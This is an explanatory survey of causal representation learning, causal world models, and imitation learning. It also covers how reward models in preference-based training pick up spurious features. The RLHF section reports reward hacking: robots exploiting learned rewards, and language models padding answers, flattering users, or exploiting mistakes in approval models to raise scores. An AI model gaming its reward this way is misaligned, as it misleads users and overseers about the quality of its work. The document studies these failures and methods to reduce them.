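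Causal representation learning is the task of finding causal variables in raw data and learning how they affect one another. Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out the research programme in 2021. Interest has grown since Richens and Everitt proved that agents that can adapt to enough distribution shifts must have learned a causal model.

### Why images alone are not enough

A common approach is to train two networks together, an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns the list back into the image. If the reconstruction is accurate, the list must contain all the information in the image, but not necessarily in a useful form. Suppose the image shows two blocks that slide along a line, a red one at position r and a blue one at position b. A list containing r + b and r − b works just as well as a list containing r and b, because we can calculate either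 from the other. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* that the same is true of any invertible transformation, because the encoder can apply it and the decoder can undo it.

The choice matters once something acts on the blocks. Pushing the red block changes r but not b. It also changes both r + b and r − b, so in the second description the push looks like an intervention on two variables.

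Restricting the decoder removes some of the ambiguity. Ahuja and colleagues proved that if the observations are a polynomial function of the latent variables and the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree, then each learned number is a weighted sum of the true latent variables plus a constant. The simplest case has one latent variable z, one learned number ẑ and polynomials of degree 2. To reproduce the data, ẑ and ẑ² must both be polynomials in z of degree at most 2. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must have the form az + c. The theorem rules out curved distortions, but mixtures such as r + b and r − b are still possible.

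### What interventions add

Suppose a clamp holds the red block in one place while the blue block moves freely, and we know which images come from that period. We can require one of the encoder's outputs to stay constant across those images. This rules out r + b and any other mixture that gives b some weight, because they all vary with b. It leaves only r, possibly shifted or rescaled. Ahuja and colleagues proved that, with a polynomial decoder, one do-intervention on each latent variable identifies all of them up to order, shift and scale. We don't need to know which variable each intervention fixed, or at what value.

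The proof uses only the fact that one variable stays constant while the others vary. Images selected from ordinary footage because the red block is in the same place in each would therefore work equally well. An AI could use them to identify the variables, but they would provide no new evidence about whether the red block moves the blue one.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues also recover the causal graph in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022). They assume that each latent variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise, and that the observations are linear functions of the latent variables. In their terms, a perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes but may leave it random, while a soft intervention only changes how the variable depends on its causes. Their example of what can go wrong has two latent variables, Z₁ and Z₂, and two observed variables,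 X₁ and X₂. Z₂ is pure noise, and N₁ is a separate noise term.

- **Model A:** Z₁ = −Z₂ + N₁, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂
- **Model B:** Z₁ = N₁, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂

Z₂ affects Z₁ in model A, while neither variable affects the other in model B. But substituting for Z₁ gives X₁ = −2N₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2N₁ − 3Z₂ in both models, so they predict the same observations and the same result for any intervention on Z₂. An intervention that removes any effect of Z₂ on Z₁ distinguishes them, because the weight of Z₂ in X₁ is then 2 in model A and 4 in model B.

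In the worst case, then, N latent variables require N interventions in addition to ordinary observation, whereas N − 1 single-variable experiments are enough when the variables are recorded. The table summarises the results. Ahuja and colleagues proved the results for polynomial and smooth functions, and Squires and colleagues proved the results for linear functions.

| Data | How latent variables produce observations | What the data identify |
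|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Polynomial | Weighted sums of the latent variables |
| Observation only, where every combination of values can occur | Polynomial | Each latent variable, up to order, shift and scale |
| One do-intervention per latent variable | Polynomial | Each latent variable, up to order, shift and scale |
| Many do-interventions per latent variable, at different values | Any smooth invertible function | Each latent variable, approximately and up to an invertible transformation |
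| One perfect intervention per latent variable | Linear, with linear causal equations | The latent variables and their graph |
| One soft intervention per latent variable | Linear, with linear causal equations | Which variables influence which, but not whether directly |

These assumptions are hard to meet with a real camera. Two solid blocks cannot be in the same place, so not every combination of positions can occur. All the results also require different values of the latent variables to produce different observations, which fails when one block hides the other.

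Often nobody knows which latent variable an intervention changed. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) addresses this case without assuming a particular form for the equations. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that if each intervention changes one latent variable, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the order of the variables. This is because we can group the interventions by target and name each group's variable arbitrarily.

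Arbitrary names and scales are harmless if the rest of the world model uses them consistently. One model of the robot's table might store the red block in slot 1 and another in slot 2. According to Kori and Russo, the two models will lead to corresponding policies as long as "push the red block" acts on the red block's slot in each, and their predictions and utilities match once the slots are relabelled.

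An agent can also use its own actions as the interventions. BISCUIT (Phillip Lippe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an action either affects a given variable or doesn't, and that the pattern of these effects is different for each variable and changes over time. *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) uses BISCUIT to build a causal world model that takes an image and a verbal description of an action and describes the next state in words. A language model that tried out its plans in this world model did better than language models reasoning without it, especially on longer plans. The environments were simple simulations, and the method needed some labelled examples to connect the latent variables to words.

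### When is an action-conditioned prediction causal?

Most world models don't come with guarantees like these. In the usual design, described by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, an encoder compresses past observations and actions into a latent state sₜ. The model then predicts the next state and observation and the reward, given the action:

P(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

The Dreamer systems learn behaviour from sequences that their own world model generates. DeepMind's Genie models generate interactive environments. Meta's V-JEPA 2 and its 2026 successor V-JEPA 2.1 predict abstract features of video instead of pixels, and researchers build robot controllers on them. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) includes prediction "under robot intervention" in its definition of a world model. But a network that takes an action as input does not necessarily predict what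 would happen if someone set that action.

Kori and Russo require consistency, in addition to positivity and the absence of an unmeasured common cause of action and outcome. Consistency means that an action in the logs has the same result as the same action set from outside. If the logs use "push the red block left" for both gentle nudges and hard shoves, the model learns their average effect in the logs, which is wrong for a planner that only shoves. Positivity fails if, for example, nobody ever pushed the red block while the blue one leaned on it. The model can then only extrapolate to that case.

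As an example of an unmeasured common cause, suppose a person collects the data by operating the robot. Half the time the red block is light, and half the time it is heavy. The operator knows which, but the camera images look the same. A push gets a light block into the goal area 90% of the time and a heavy one 30% of the time. The operator pushes 80% of the light blocks and 20% of the heavy ones, so most of the pushes in the logs are of light blocks:

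P(goal | push) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

P(goal | do(push)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

A world model trained on the logs will predict 78%, and more logs from the same operator will not change that. Choosing pushes at random would correct the prediction, and so would using a force sensor to add the block's weight to the state.

A prediction that meets all three conditions is interventional but not counterfactual. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, notes that even a perfect conventional world model gives only a separate distribution of outcomes for each action. The model does not determine how the outcomes of two actions are related in a single case, as with the severe patients in the hospital.

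### Tests under distribution shift

Some systems with "causal" in their names are causal only in the sense of causal attention. *CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a "causal semantic expert" that uses a pretrained video encoder and a history of past frames, with an attention mask that keeps future frames from the part that generates actions. In tests on a real robot with changed surroundings, lighting and objects, it raised the average success rate from 27.5% to 70.0%, but this large improvement is not evidence for causal structure.

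*Causal dynamics learning*, which Zizhao Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits the name better. It starts from given state variables and learns which of them each variable's next value depends on. A prediction about the blue block can then leave out, for example, the position of a lamp. Kori and Russo say that such sparse dependencies can improve generalisation.

In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) tested this kind of structure in a simulated task where an agent pushes a block. During training, irrelevant variables were strongly correlated with how the agent touched the block, and at test time the researchers reversed the correlation. A plain predictor's error rose by a factor of 2.9. The error of a model with an explicit, learned connection from agent to block rose by a factor of 3.1, although that model's estimate of what the action itself changed hardly got worse. In two further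 runs, intervening on the irrelevant variables during training while keeping the state and action the same reduced the error under the reversed correlation by 44% and 55%.

The main method intervenes on actions. It saves the full state of a simulator and runs it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action. Everything else is identical, including the random noise, so any difference between the two futures comes from the choice of action. The model learns to predict this difference as well as the future itself. A control model trains on the same runs but never compares them. Neither model has an explicit causal graph in this experiment, so the comparison tests the use of interventions in training, not the use of causal structure.

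The table compares the method with the control on a task in which a robot finger pushes a block. The figures are averages over three versions of the benchmark, and the middle column covers cases where the choice of action affected the block's movement.

| Change at test time | Error in predicted effect of action | Error in predicted future |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading visual cue reversed | 3.9% lower | 52.8% higher |
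| Mass and friction changed, visual cue made uninformative | 20.3% lower | 51.5% higher |
| Mass and friction changed, visual cue reversed | 19.5% lower | 51.1% higher |

The method made the model better at predicting what its actions change but much worse at predicting what happens overall. Most of the decline in overall prediction comes from training from scratch. When Resani and Shi fine-tuned an already trained model, its overall error changed by between −4% and +2%, while its error in predicting the effects of actions under changed physics fell by 13%. This has not yet led to better control. Adding the training to an existing planner changed its success rate by at most 3 percentage points. The method also requires a simulator, because two real trials never share exactly the same state and noise.

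Resani and Shi also compared their approach with *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which hides objects from the model during training so that it has to infer them from the others. Hiding an object changes the model's input but not the world. On the same block-pushing videos, training on real interventions gave 12% lower error in predicting effects and 30% lower error overall.

Separating a model's latent variables does not by itself make them causal, and it has had mixed results. *CausalDreamer* (2026) reports that its model scored an average of 0.307 on six altered tasks, compared with 0.246 for the model it was based on. The new model did better with distracting backgrounds and a changed object, but worse on all three tasks with a changed maze. In entirely new environments, neither model planned meaningfully better than chance.

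### Which actions count as interventions?

All these results assume that we can tell which real actions correspond to which interventions in a model. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald use a dialogue to show why that is difficult in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025). Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A's distribution will stay the same. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too and should change only B. Omar tries other actions until A keeps its old distribution, and Sofia considers her prediction confirmed.

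But her prediction could not have failed, because she accepts an action as an intervention on B only if it leaves the distribution of A unchanged, which is what she predicted. The test would have given the same result if B caused A and Omar's action happened to cancel that influence. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, under this interpretation, every causal Bayesian network that fits the observational data automatically predicts the effects of interventions correctly. They also proved that no interpretation can avoid this circularity and still satisfy four properties that seem natural.

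They give up some of those properties and describe five interpretations that do allow experiments to refute a causal model. In practice, experimenters can also decide in advance what an action stands for. If Omar and Sofia had agreed that turning a particular dial counts as do(B = 5), the first result would have counted against either her model or their assumption about the dial. In a randomised trial, we think a coin flip affects recovery only through the treatment because of what we know about coins, not because of the trial's results.

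Researchers have less outside knowledge to rely on when the variables are latent, because the variables themselves come from the data. The data can still sometimes contradict the claim that an action changed only one of them. In the linear setting of Squires and colleagues, an action on a single latent variable changes the inverse covariance matrix of the observations by a matrix of rank 1 or 2, meaning in at most two independent directions. They turn this into a statistical test. If the latent variables describe the state of a cell and the actions are exposures to different drugs, researchers could use the test to exclude drugs that act on several mechanisms at once.

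### Do structural causal models suit the everyday world?

*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) questions the assumptions of structural causal models, including the assumption that causes form a graph without cycles. When two billiard balls collide, one observer might say that ball A launched ball B, and another that ball B stopped ball A. In a ring of dominoes, each domino can knock over either neighbour, so the direction of the causal arrows depends on which domino someone pushes and which way.

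Lange and Kording acknowledge that SCMs have been extended to cyclic graphs. Each object can also have a separate variable at every moment, so that arrows run only forward in time. Lange and Kording call this accurate but cumbersome for the billiard balls, though world models already predict one step at a time. The approach works only if the steps are short enough. In one of Resani and Shi's simulations, six objects in a ring affected one another in turn. When the model received every stage of the process, it recovered the direct connections almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 out of 1 for accuracy. When four stages passed between observations, the score fell to 0.337, while the error in predicting the next state hardly changed. With long gaps, A affecting B and B affecting C looks the same as A affecting both directly.

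Another common assumption is that learning about one mechanism gives no information about any other. Lange and Kording object that similar objects tend to work in similar ways. Someone who finds an unfamiliar push button in a dark room will guess that it turns on the light, as a toggle switch would. Researchers have built such similarities into SCMs and found that this speeds up learning, but it requires changing or abandoning the assumption.

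Lange and Kording also argue that the search for identifiability can distract from an agent's need for a model good enough to act on. SCMs have worked well in medicine and economics, where experts choose the variables and the assumptions roughly hold. In other settings, Lange and Kording suggest keeping several plausible models and averaging their predictions. A robot that cannot tell whether the red block is attached to the blue one could plan a push by weighing both possibilities.

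## Can a system trained only by watching others learn what its own actions will do?

The robot operator in the previous section knew which blocks were heavy, so a world model trained on the operator's logs overestimated how often a push would work. Many other AI systems also learn from records of people's choices. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict what the expert did from what the expert observed. Language models start out in much the same way, learning to predict the next token of text that people wrote.

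### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the second receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both match the recorded driver closely, but only the second drives well. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on. This is an example of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

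Suppose a recording has 300 frames, the driver brakes for 30 of them in a row, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 298 frames, missing only the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. On the road, the same policy never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

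In this recording, P(brake | light on) is 29/30 and P(brake | light off) is 1/270. But if somebody switched the light on by hand, the driver would not react, so P(brake | do(light on)) and P(brake | do(light off)) are equal. A policy that depends only on the true causes of the driver's actions, such as a pedestrian in the road, keeps working when the light's behavior changes.

De Haan and colleagues tested for causal confusion in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In one version of each task, but not the other, the learner could see the expert's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both kinds of learner predicted new expert data almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, seeing the previous action improved the learner's predictions but made it play worse.

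The same pattern appears when researchers haven't deliberately added a clue. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, scoring 0.834 compared with 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and had roughly twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

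### Finding the true causes by intervention

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to train policies for every possible set of causes and then test them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ such sets, so they use a single network that takes a list of permitted variables as an extra input. During training, the program picks lists at random and blanks out every variable that is not on the list. Afterwards there are two ways to find the right list:

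- **Running the policies.** The system tries out different lists in the environment and records the total reward. It then estimates how much each variable helps or hurts, which avoids having to test every list.
- **Asking the expert.** The system looks for situations in which the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there.

In the driving example, a short test drive would be enough to rule out the policies that depend on the light.

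Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, had 14 variables, which gave 16,384 possible lists of causes. Running the policies identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also identified them, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. DAgger needed tens of thousands of queries to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, however, asking the expert did not work.

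The method needs separate variables to switch on and off. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the variables of one task so that each number combined several, performance fell. This is the same problem as r + b and r − b in the previous section. If a number mixes a cause with a distraction, no list can include one without the other.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated their solution in simplified environments, where they had added the misleading variable themselves. The paper addresses a common case that arises naturally, in which a policy that receives several recent observations learns to repeat the expert's last action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues instead vary the system's starting state. Their method does not require asking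 the expert anything, and under certain assumptions it never hides a variable that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

Causal confusion is still a problem in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists robot policies that depend on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. So far each case has needed either its own fix or a general but laborious one, which is to ask an expert during training, as DAgger does. Some researchers reject the causal description and blame a distribution shift caused by the policy's actions affecting what it observes next. The two accounts are compatible in the braking example. The light misleads the policy only because the policy has taken over from the driver, and recording what an expert would do in the policy's own situations breaks the correlation between the light and the correct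 action.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

The driver's reason for braking was visible in the recordings. Imitation can also fail because the expert acts on information that the records leave out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records that show only which box the expert opened and what was in it. According to those records:

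P(open box 1) = 0.5

P(prize | open box 1) = 1

Both predictions are correct about the expert. But suppose the model chooses a box by following its own predictions. It picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, when the true chance is 50%.

When the expert opens box 1, that is evidence that the prize is in box 1. When the model opens box 1, it is not, because the model chose without knowing where the prize was. The model's choice is an intervention, so the factor that describes how the expert chooses drops out, as in the truncated factorisation formula:

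P(prize | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) × 1 + P(prize in box 2) × 0 = 0.5

Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken inference a self-delusion. To avoid it, a system has to know the causal structure, because the prediction of certain success would be right if opening a box put the prize in it.

The error can grow as a model keeps acting. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, but plays it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that doesn't know which is best starts with a probability of 20% for each. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. There are two ways to update:

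- **Counting its own choice as evidence.** An expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best (0.6 compared with 0.1), and the loss is a third as likely if it is the best (0.25 compared with 0.75). Together these double the odds, so the probability that machine 3 is best rises to 33%, even though it has just lost.
- **Treating its own choice as an intervention.** Only the loss counts, and the probability falls to about 8%.

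Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each version. The version that counted its own choices as evidence got stuck playing mostly a wrong machine in two runs, while the version that treated its choices as interventions settled on the best machine in all three.

### What training on the model's own actions changes

A system can learn to predict correctly without using do() if its training data include its own actions. Suppose the model opens boxes during training and learns to predict what it will find. Its choice of box no longer depends on the hidden variable, as in a randomised trial, so P(prize | open box 1) in the new data is 0.5, which is the correct answer.

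To teach the model good actions as well as good predictions, Ortega and colleagues add an expert who watches it. After the model takes an action, the expert reveals what the right action would have been, and training makes the right action more likely in the same situation. The interaction then continues from the model's own action. In the slot-machine example, the model would learn to choose as the expert would, given a history of the model's own uninformed choices.

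This resembles DAgger, but DAgger is meant to cover situations missing from the expert's records. A perfect predictor of the expert wouldn't need that coverage but would still go wrong in the two-box game.

The scheme also needs the expert to be present. If the model picks box 2 when the record shows the expert opening box 1, the record can't be used to continue the game. Switching to a record in which the expert opened box 2 would be a mistake, because the prize was in a different place in that game. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning to act from fixed records, and said a solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

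Language models face the same difficulty because the text they generate becomes part of the input for what they generate next. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food restaurant's chatbot that makes up a claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu. When a person writes this, they have usually seen the menu. A model that treats its own claim as equally good evidence will continue as if cheeseburgers were available. The effect is small if the rest of the conversation settles the facts, for example because the prompt includes the menu, but it can be large if the conversation is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more. Training later models on a model's output would reinforce such errors.

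### Reward models and what accompanies approval

Many developers train language models further by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

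P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the score. The reward model learns passively, from other people's judgements of answers that already exist. Training a language model against it then changes the answers, which can break the correlations that made the reward model accurate.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues measured the damage from causal confusion in simulated robot tasks. They generated more than 52,000 comparisons from a known true reward and trained a reward model on them. They trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true reward.

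| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the worse robot the higher score, so the fault was in the learned reward, not the robot's training. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction rather than closer to the mouth, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored higher than one in the mouth. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved its performance.

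The comparisons in this experiment came from the true reward, so careless or biased judges can't explain the result. Testing on new comparisons of the same kind didn't reveal the problem, because accuracy on them was high. A test on different data can be more informative. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy outside its training distribution and the success of robots trained with that model. The paper's method also uses people's stated reasons for some of their preferences, which help to separate the features that mattered to them from features that were only correlated with those. Ordinary methods, by contrast, soon stopped improving with more comparisons.

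### Length and flattery

For language models, the best-known misleading feature is length. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a reward model can learn to reward it. A hidden variable makes some answers both better and longer, while the simulated judges rate answers only on quality. The reward model, which has each answer's length and a noisy measure of its quality, gives length a weight of about 0.53, although the true effect is zero. Length helps to predict quality because the measure is noisy, and would add no information if the measure were perfect. A language model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

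Simply penalising length has drawbacks, since longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of reducing the influence of length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can shift the pressure to others.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that agreement with a user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. If that agreement is a real cause of their approval, a reward model with a perfect causal model of approval would still reward flattery. Removing the flattery requires deciding that some causes of approval should not count.

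*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method that uses a language model to decide which qualities ought to matter for each question, such as factual accuracy. Crome then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these respects, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The rewriting may also change other things, because a clearer answer is often longer. To counter this, Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as tied. For example, two answers about income tax are equally useless for a question about volcanoes, so the reward model learns to ignore their differences in length and style.

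On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome raised the average accuracy of one model from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. Crome had the higher average in all six combinations of base model and training method, but did worse on ordinary chat in five. Srivastava and colleagues also tested both methods using transformations that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing. Accuracy on this test was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench for Crome and 21.5% lower for RRM, so most of the fragility remained.

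*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network instead of the data. Its model, CausalRM, divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from only one. Training limits how much information that part can carry and removes from the other part anything that predicts preferences. To test robustness to flattery, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both.

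| Reward model | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy with the misleading phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| GoalRM (trained to separate good and bad answers internally) | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM (limits information but has no second part) | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

This is evidence of robustness to a stock phrase, which is very different from telling users what they want to hear. In a separate mathematics test, CausalRM's scores hardly varied with answer length. The other models gave shorter answers higher scores, so the test did not cover the usual bias towards long ones.

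It is also unclear how much of the improvement depends on causality. CausalRM's training objective involves no interventions, and a misleading feature that predicts preferences in the training data would help the scoring component just as a real cause would. InfoRM's results suggest that limiting the information accounts for much of the benefit. Crome is closer to an experiment because it deliberately changes one quality of an answer, but the change and the choice of which qualities matter both come from a language model.

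### Learning to experiment by trial and error

The failures so far come from systems trained on records of experts at work. A system trained on records of experiments can learn the more general skill of finding out what causes what. Researchers first showed that networks could learn this skill by acting. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a network by reward on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Their tasks were a long series of short games, each with a different causal graph.

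Each graph had five variables, one of them hidden. The network could carry out four interventions. Each one set a visible variable to 5 and showed what happened to the others. Then the game set one variable to −5, and the network had to choose the variable that would have the highest value. If it had found that raising B lowers C, for instance, C would be a good choice when the game lowered B. The network received no instruction in causal reasoning, only a reward equal to the value of the variable it chose.

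Dasgupta and colleagues then froze the network's weights and tested it on 408 graphs whose structures had not appeared in training. They compared it with a network that could only look at cases in which a variable happened to equal 5. The network that could intervene did significantly better when a hidden confounder affected the variable set by the game, but only marginally better over all the graphs. It also learned to choose its experiments well, earning more reward than a version that intervened at random.

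### Learning to experiment from records

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network could learn to experiment without acting during training. They recorded an expert playing games that each had five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the results, and then made the intervention that would best raise a given target variable. They then trained a network to imitate the expert from these records by behavioural cloning.

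In the training graphs, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly. In the test graphs, D strongly influenced E, and in the hardest version setting D was the best way to raise E. The network carried out its own experiments on the test graphs and earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with simple rules, such as repeating whatever intervention had produced the highest value of the target, or choosing the variable most strongly correlated with it. The network's choices were much closer to the best possible strategy than to any of these rules.

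The network could also adapt its experiments. In games with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, it learned to test only those five, even for combinations it had not seen before.

The results were much worse when the network could only watch the variables before choosing, without experimenting, or when it trained on a smaller variety of graphs. The network generalised well after training on 1,277 different structures, less well with 428, and poorly with 195. All the graphs were small and had no cycles, and the network had exactly the inputs and actions that the game required.

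### Why this does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what observational data about a system can show about interventions on it. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained learned a procedure for finding effects, then carried out that procedure on each new graph to obtain interventional data. They did not ask it to predict the effect of D on E from its training data, which contained no such effect.

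The network was passive, but its training data were not purely observational, because they included an expert's interventions and their results. Pearl argued in 2018 that a system that only optimises some property of observed data can't get beyond the level of association. Lampinen and colleagues reply that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

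A change to the two-box game shows why imitation can work here. Suppose the expert does not know where the prize is. It opens a box at random and, if it finds the frog, opens the other. In records of this expert, the first box opened holds the prize half the time, and when it holds the frog, the second always holds the prize. Predictions based on these records remain correct when a model opens the boxes itself. Similarly, the expert in Lampinen and colleagues' games ran its experiments in an order that did not depend on the hidden graph, and it based its final choice on recorded results.

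### What this implies for language models

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. The task was to discover whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward, by changing one object at a time and seeing whether choosing it earned the reward. Each prompt contained four complete example games, in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the answer was the third property, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It did much worse when texture was the missing property and the experimenter in the examples stopped testing after the first success, because those examples never showed anyone trying texture.

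Explanations can also make up for missing experiments. In a related task, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on scenes where the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which property mattered. In later scenes, a different object stood out in each property. Networks that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the distinctive shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the distinctive texture.

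Internet text contains many reports of experiments with explanations, from scientific papers to accounts of how somebody fixed a program. A language model could therefore learn ways of experimenting that work on new problems, as well as memorise the causal facts people have written down. But the same text is full of statements by people who knew things they didn't mention. For example, a doctor's note may give a diagnosis without the scan that led to it. A model that imitates such notes can learn to write confident diagnoses without having seen a scan, and then to reason from them as if it had seen one.

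Developers now also train language models by having them act, for example by writing programs and running them. The training data then includes the model's own guesses and their consequences. If a program fails because the model guessed a function's name wrong, the model gets no reward for continuing as if the guess had been right. Lampinen and colleagues expected this kind of training to produce more reliable causal strategies than passive learning alone. How much it helps depends on where the reward comes from. Running a program tests whether it works, but if the reward comes from a model of human approval, acting can also teach the language model to exploit mistakes in the approval model.

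## Must an agent that adapts to change have learned a causal model?

The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained could cope with a new causal graph because it could experiment on it. Agents often have to act without experimenting first. A doctor who moves to a new ward, for example, has to treat the first patient sensibly, knowing only what is different about the ward. Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must already know to adapt in this way.

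Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned at least an approximate causal model of its environment if it does well under a large enough set of changes. This holds regardless of the agent's architecture and training. The answer had not been obvious. Causal models help with planning and with transferring knowledge to new situations, and people use them, but they are hard to learn, and AI systems had become very capable without anyone building explicit causal models into them.

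### The agent and the changes it has to handle

The setting is a causal influence diagram with one decision, D, and one utility, U. The other variables describe the environment and must include every common cause. The agent may observe some of them or none. It receives a description of the distribution shift and responds with a policy, without retraining or trial runs. Its regret is how much worse this policy does than the best one for the changed environment.

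The shifts are built from local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables, written do(V = f(V)). If f always gives the same value, this is the familiar do(X = x). Other examples are moving an object ten centimetres to the left or turning every "yes" into a "no". The variable can still depend on its causes afterwards. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives the example of a coin toss that determines whether a player rolls a six-sided or a twelve-sided die. If an intervention adds 1 to every result except 12, which becomes 1, the result still depends on the coin.

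Richens and Everitt chose local interventions because these are well defined whatever the causal graph is. By contrast, an instruction to make Y depend on X would be impossible to carry out if Y already caused X, so an agent that received it would learn something about the graph.

A mixture of local interventions applies one of several at random, with fixed probabilities. For example, no single local intervention can turn a coin that always lands heads into a fair one, but applying do(heads) half the time and do(tails) half the time can. Mixtures can produce any distribution over the environment's variables. The theorems require the agent to cope with all such mixtures, and also with losing some of its observations.

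Two further assumptions are needed. The first is that the decision does not affect the environment, or more exactly that no variable is both an effect of the decision and a cause of the utility. Diagnosis meets this condition, because naming a disease does not change which disease the patient has, but driving does not. The second is that the best policy depends on the environment. If one option were always best, an agent could choose it every time without knowing anything about the environment.

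### The three theorems

Theorem 1 applies to agents with zero regret. In almost all environments that meet the two assumptions, such an agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that directly or indirectly influences the utility. "Almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One kind of exception is an environment where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to respond to that variable, so we can't learn about the variable from the agent's choices.

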